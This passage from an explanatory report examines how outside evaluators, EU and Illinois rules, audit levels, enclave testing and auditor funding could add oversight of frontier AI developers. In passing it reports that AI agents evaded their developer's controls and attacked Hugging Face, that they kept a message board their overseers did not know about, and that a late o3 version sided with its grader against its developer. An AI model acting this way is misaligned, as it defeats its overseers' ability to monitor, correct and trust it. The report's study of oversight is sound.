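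Removing METR soon after a critical report would hurt Anthropic, because people would notice. It would be easier for Anthropic to answer METR's questions more slowly, or to pick a friendlier organisation next time. METR could describe such changes publicly if its agreement allows, so its right to report on limits to its access is very important. Anthropic now has one evaluator in the top tier. Having several would also help, because a company could not easily replace all of them at once.

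### Credibility before results

A company benefits from embedded evaluators as soon as it announces them. Reuters says AI companies promote outside evaluation as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down, and Infobae notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called METR's access "the best news I've seen all week" and hoped it would become standard. He had good reason to welcome it, but METR had not yet reported anything it had learned through that access.

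METR has worried for years about making companies look safer than they are. In 2024 a staff member wrote in a forum discussion that METR did not want to "safety-wash" by accident. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* corrected some people's belief that METR officially oversaw all the leading developers and would warn the public about anything alarming. At the time, METR had only tried out informal procedures with a few companies and had no formal arrangements or promises of access. METR now has a formal arrangement with at least Anthropic, so the belief is less mistaken than it was. But a reader who hears that METR is inside OpenAI could easily assume that it is watching the whole company, when its main assessment there covers one training run.

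Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that better access lets reviewers form a clearer picture and point out problems. According to ETV Bharat, he gave METR's November assessment as an example. That work began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, but it is the closest thing so far to a first report from the embedded evaluators. It supports McCandlish's argument, because METR reached its own conclusions and was able to publish an unwelcome one about the early warning threshold.

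The assessment also shows how much a company can remove even when it has no veto. METR responded to Anthropic's heavy redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR says some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they conceal. METR's right to criticise redactions is less useful in those cases, because it can tell readers only that it disagrees. The embedded team's agreement limits redactions to narrow categories, and the team's first report will show whether Anthropic removes less under those rules.

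That report will also need to come out sooner. METR's opinion on the models of 15 July appeared 113 days later, after Anthropic had released several newer ones. A permanent team inside the company does not have to negotiate access and learn its way around for each review, so it should be able to publish faster. Apollo did not say when its four months at OpenAI would begin. If they started when OpenAI signed the agreement, they will end in mid-March 2027.

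## Laws, public bodies and audit proposals that would add observers

METR and Apollo Research work inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies invited them. A law can give outsiders access that a company cannot withdraw, but it does not supply people who know what to look for. The European Union has had the power to require such access since August 2026. In the United States, only Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers, and the requirement starts in 2028.

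### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act puts the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, in charge of overseeing general-purpose AI models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can send a developer a binding request for documents and fine it for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the information is insufficient, the Commission can test the model itself. Under the Act, fines for these developers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

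The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office first used them on 29 August. In one set of requests, it asked developers about the safety and security of their models, monitoring after release, and independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes later incidents at the companies as the rules' first enforcement test. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

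A request for documents takes little expert time, because officials do not have to elicit anything from a model. But a developer has no document about an ability it has overlooked. OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board in July, so even an honest answer from them then might have left it out.

A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises the EU's AI Office on what to look for. The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, almost a year after it first called for applications, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can vote by simple majority to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand information, test the model and request changes. The panel can also ask for a developer's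 documents if at least 20 members agree, but the AI Office may refuse.

"Reason to suspect" is a much lower standard than proof, so the panel could in principle issue an alert when evaluators can't rule out a dangerous ability. Its members rely on the Commission for access to anything that isn't public, though the Commission can have them carry out a model evaluation. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, how hard they are to monitor, and AI that improves itself. It first met in person on 23 November (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

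Most of the experts work at universities, but some belong to the small group who already evaluate frontier models. The list includes Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who investigated the Hugging Face breach. It also includes Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes AI auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, seven of whom are on the list. Advising the Commission takes time that the evaluators on the panel could spend testing models, so the panel adds fewer observers than its size suggests.

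Panel members' other work could also cause conflicts. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* quotes the rule that a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider of AI models. Apollo and METR both have agreements with OpenAI, but members sit on the panel as individuals. They must publish their interests, and the AI Office has to manage any conflicts. A stricter rule that also covered members' employers would exclude some of the people who know most about unreleased models.

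The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI makes developers who sign it responsible for finding outside evaluators. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess a model for systemic (very large-scale) risk and give them adequate access. That access can include the model's internal signals, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

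The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't secure a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception is reasonable because qualified evaluators may not exist, but it makes the duty weakest in the fields with the fewest experts. A developer that offers very little time or insists on harsh publication terms will also find fewer willing evaluators, so the AI Office would have to check what the developer offered as well as how hard it searched. The AI Office asked about external evaluations in its August requests, which suggests that it has at least started looking into this.

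### Illinois and the rest of the United States

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law in July 2026 that requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. These include Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

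The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to give its auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The lead auditor has to sign the report. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

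State officials may never see the redacted parts of the report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. However, the Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one. Another law firm, Cooley (2026), sees the audit duty as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

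The auditor judges only whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. A framework is the developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including the capability thresholds it uses. The Act specifies which subjects the plan must address but lets the developer decide how to address them. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company followed a weak plan exactly, without running the model. The Act does require the plan to cover risks from models used only inside the company, so an auditor would have reason to ask about unreleased research models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

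Penalties are low for companies of this size. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of the revenue of any developer the law covers, and the fine for each later violation is up to $3 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* very roughly estimates that a thorough audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. A developer could therefore save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine, though it would also face a lawsuit from the attorney general and a lot of bad publicity.

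Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the July breach might not have qualified. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. OpenAI's agents evaded its controls during a test designed to bring out hacking, and lawyers could argue about whether this exclusion applies.

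California and New York have similar laws on transparency and incident reporting. Neither requires independent audits, and New York's does not protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI has endorsed the approach shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

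California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors through which people could also report an auditor's misconduct. As of July 2026, DLA Piper counted Illinois's law as the only one in the country that required AI audits. It added that independent audits were under consideration elsewhere, citing a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal "Great American AI Act". If Congress passes a law with equivalent audits and incident reporting, Illinois can let developers comply with that law instead of its own.

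On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It could put auditors into these companies more than a year before Illinois does. Because it is voluntary, the companies can largely decide what those auditors examine.

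| Rule or body | Who gets to look | Who judges | Who pays | Start | Where the experts come from | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | officials, and experts they appoint | the Commission | not found | 2 August 2026 | its staff and the scientific panel | Mondaq, artificialintelligenceact.eu |
| EU scientific panel | 60 experts, through the Commission | the panel votes on alerts; the Commission acts | members get paid for specific tasks | 1 June 2026 | mostly universities | artificialintelligenceact.eu, European Commission |
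| EU code of practice | evaluators the developer finds | the evaluators; the AI Office checks compliance | not found | enforcement from August 2026 | outside evaluation organisations | Future of Life Institute, Mondaq |
| Illinois | an auditor the developer hires | the auditor; the attorney general can sue | the developer | 1 January 2028 | firms that employ or hire frontier safety experts | Illinois General Assembly |
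| White House Accord | an external auditor | not found | not found | signed 29 September 2026 | not found | Associated Press |

### How much an audit can establish

An "audit" could be three weeks of sending questions to a model or several years of inspecting a whole company, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how confident an auditor can be. The main difference from Charnock and colleagues' access levels is that the AALs cover the company's decisions and computing hardware as well as its models. The costs and dates below are the paper's estimates from January 2026, and it stresses that the costs are very uncertain.

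| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | weeks to a few months | answers and written reasoning from several versions of a model; a few internal documents | abilities that take skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | already |
| AAL-2 | months | a limited view of models' internals; internal records; interviews with staff | problems in anything the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more | 2026 |
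| AAL-3 | several years | all models, in full, and any process or decision the auditor asks about | very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | several million dollars a year | possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | continuous | all of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | several million dollars a year | possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 would be a poor way to discover new abilities because, according to the paper, it misses those that require sophisticated elicitation. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, which included staff interviews and access to internal records, seem closer to AAL-2.

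The paper argues that auditors must examine the whole company because they can assess one model correctly and still miss dangers elsewhere. A developer has many models, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In June 2026, a fair audit of OpenAI's released models could have missed the agents that were about to attack Hugging Face.

Audits also go out of date. The paper proposes that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards, and that the finding be downgraded automatically when those conditions change. Illinois requires an audit only once a year, and models' time horizon can grow several times over in that period.

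Better technology could ease one dispute over access. When evaluators test a model through its developer's servers, the developer can see their questions and could train the next model on them. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but developers almost never hand over a model. In August 2026, AVERI and Google published a way to resolve this, which MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* calls a double-blind evaluation.

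AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's encrypted model both went into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran, and the hardware then proved that it was running exactly that code. Each side could hide trade secrets in its code, but the hidden parts could call only functions from an approved list, none of which could send data over the network. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score.

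The trial demonstrated the method on an easy case. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of a family that was more than a year old, and it fitted on a single chip. AVERI could not inspect all the code, and Google's services helped verify the enclave, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The enclave is thought to add less than 5% to the computing cost. Agreeing the contracts and reviewing the code took people much longer, and this work uses expert time, which evaluators lack.

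The method works well for a fixed list of questions, especially secret ones about weapons or software flaws. It is harder to use for elicitation by hand, because an evaluator has to read an answer, think of something new to try and perhaps change the tools, and each new piece of code may need both sides' approval.

Apollo Research proposes that outsiders examine the training run as well, in three stages. Evaluators would first test unfinished versions of a model, then look at the data and rewards that shaped it, and finally review how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo worries that a tendency to deceive could appear halfway through training and become hidden before the end. It has some evidence that such tendencies change a lot during a run. In an experiment with unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, a late version sided with whatever was grading it, against its developer's wishes,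 in 87% of attempts at one scenario, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This result supports watching the whole run, although the behaviour grew towards the end rather than disappearing. Apollo also argues that outside examination would never delay a release because it would happen alongside training.

### Who pays, who chooses and who may speak

Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, an arrangement that has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a common fund instead. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million in 2025 by the article's estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would rotate between companies after a set period. At the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit, a $10 million contribution would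 pay for up to ten audits a year.

Brundage has also suggested pooled funding, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI took no payment for the test with Google. It refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free use of their models, as METR does. Pooled funding would remove an auditor's fear of losing a client, but the auditor would still depend on the company for access.

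*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes a tiered accreditation system to determine who is qualified to do this work. Auditors would earn a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could earn further ones in specialities such as biosecurity or hacking. People without a certificate could still do technical work under an accredited lead auditor. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the system and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American public companies.

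In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. The verdict would have affected how long OpenAI had to share revenue with Microsoft and how long Microsoft could use some of OpenAI's research. In their announcement, the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel or what tests it would use. In April 2026 they amended the agreement so that the revenue payments would run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, which removed the panel's main purpose. Verifying a claim would have been very hard. To judge Astra in September, for instance, the experts would have had to decide which of its two ARC-AGI-3 scores to accept.

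Many useful observers will never have a contract or a certificate. An independent researcher who tries to make a model do something dangerous may lose access for breaking the developer's terms of service, or may fear a lawsuit. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes three remedies. Researchers would file standard reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that legally protect people who test in good faith, much as software companies do for those who report security flaws. A shared system would pass each report to everyone it concerns, because a flaw in one company's model often affects others.

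*Frontier AI Auditing* supports such protection if researchers disclose responsibly and don't misuse what they find. It warns against blanket immunity, which could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable when an audited model causes harm. Developers could promise most of this protection now, without a new law. It is probably also the easiest way to add observers, since people like the GPT-3 players of 2020 are already experimenting. However, sorting the useful reports from the mistaken ones would also take expert time.

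Employees see more than any of these outsiders. The Illinois law protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law, and large developers must let them report anonymously inside the company. The protection covers reports to government authorities and to certain people within the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR.

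### Whether there would be enough auditors

The main objection to audit duties is that they create demand for experts faster than anyone can train them. Companies would then hire whoever was available, and the audits would become a formality. A calculation with invented workloads gives an idea of the numbers.

If Illinois's law covers eight developers and each audit takes six people half a year, the audits would require 8 × 6 × 26 = 1,248 person-weeks a year, or about 27 full-time auditors. The EU's code could require more. If the same eight developers each released four models a year that needed outside testing for four kinds of risk, they would need 128 evaluations. If each evaluation took five people 20 business days, the work would need about 56 full-time evaluators.

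Outside evaluators employ perhaps 1,300 people, which seems manageable in total, but these people aren't interchangeable. If all eight developers released a model in the same month, they would need 40 biosecurity specialists at once, and hacking experts couldn't replace them. The exception in the EU's code would then apply just when several new models had arrived.

Independence rules further reduce the number of experts available for audits. Many experts own shares in frontier developers, and these are hard to sell while the companies are private. A common guideline in other industries limits each client to 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor paid equally by only eight frontier developers would get 12.5% of its fees from each, which exceeds the stricter limit. It would need other clients, whose audits would occupy some of the same staff.

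*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges the shortage and argues that the field can grow out of it. Its best idea is to train academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and would benefit from the income. Large accounting or law firms could lead audits and hire specialists for the technical parts, and software could take over routine checks. The Illinois law fits this plan because it accepts an auditor that has experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It also gives the field about 18 months to prepare. If METR kept growing at its rate since 2024, it would add about 15 people in that time, so most of the new auditors would have to come from elsewhere.

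Bringing in large firms would relieve the shortage but make it more likely that audits only check whether required steps were completed. A less expert auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic had surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6 without noticing the flaw that METR found in the answer options. Such an auditor could still competently provide the description that the Illinois law calls for, of whether the developer has "substantially complied".

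Financial auditing gives both sides some support. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and ignored signs of fraud there. Tech Policy Press cites research finding that such incentives systematically bias financial auditors towards management. Congress created the PCAOB after Enron and other scandals, but weak audits remain common. The board's staff reported that in about 46% of the audits its inspectors reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick many riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, this is a poor record for a profession with far more people and much more settled standards than AI auditing.

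But the figure exists only because somebody inspects the auditors. Some of the reforms also seem to work. Research has found that financial audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings, as Illinois will require. Illinois has not adopted the costlier safeguards. Its law creates no body to inspect auditors and lets developers choose their auditors. Without an inspector, state officials would have a redacted report and no easy way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access and comparing the conclusions. If a state or a common fund paid for this at one developer in eight each year, the number of auditors in the first calculation above would rise from 27 to about 31.
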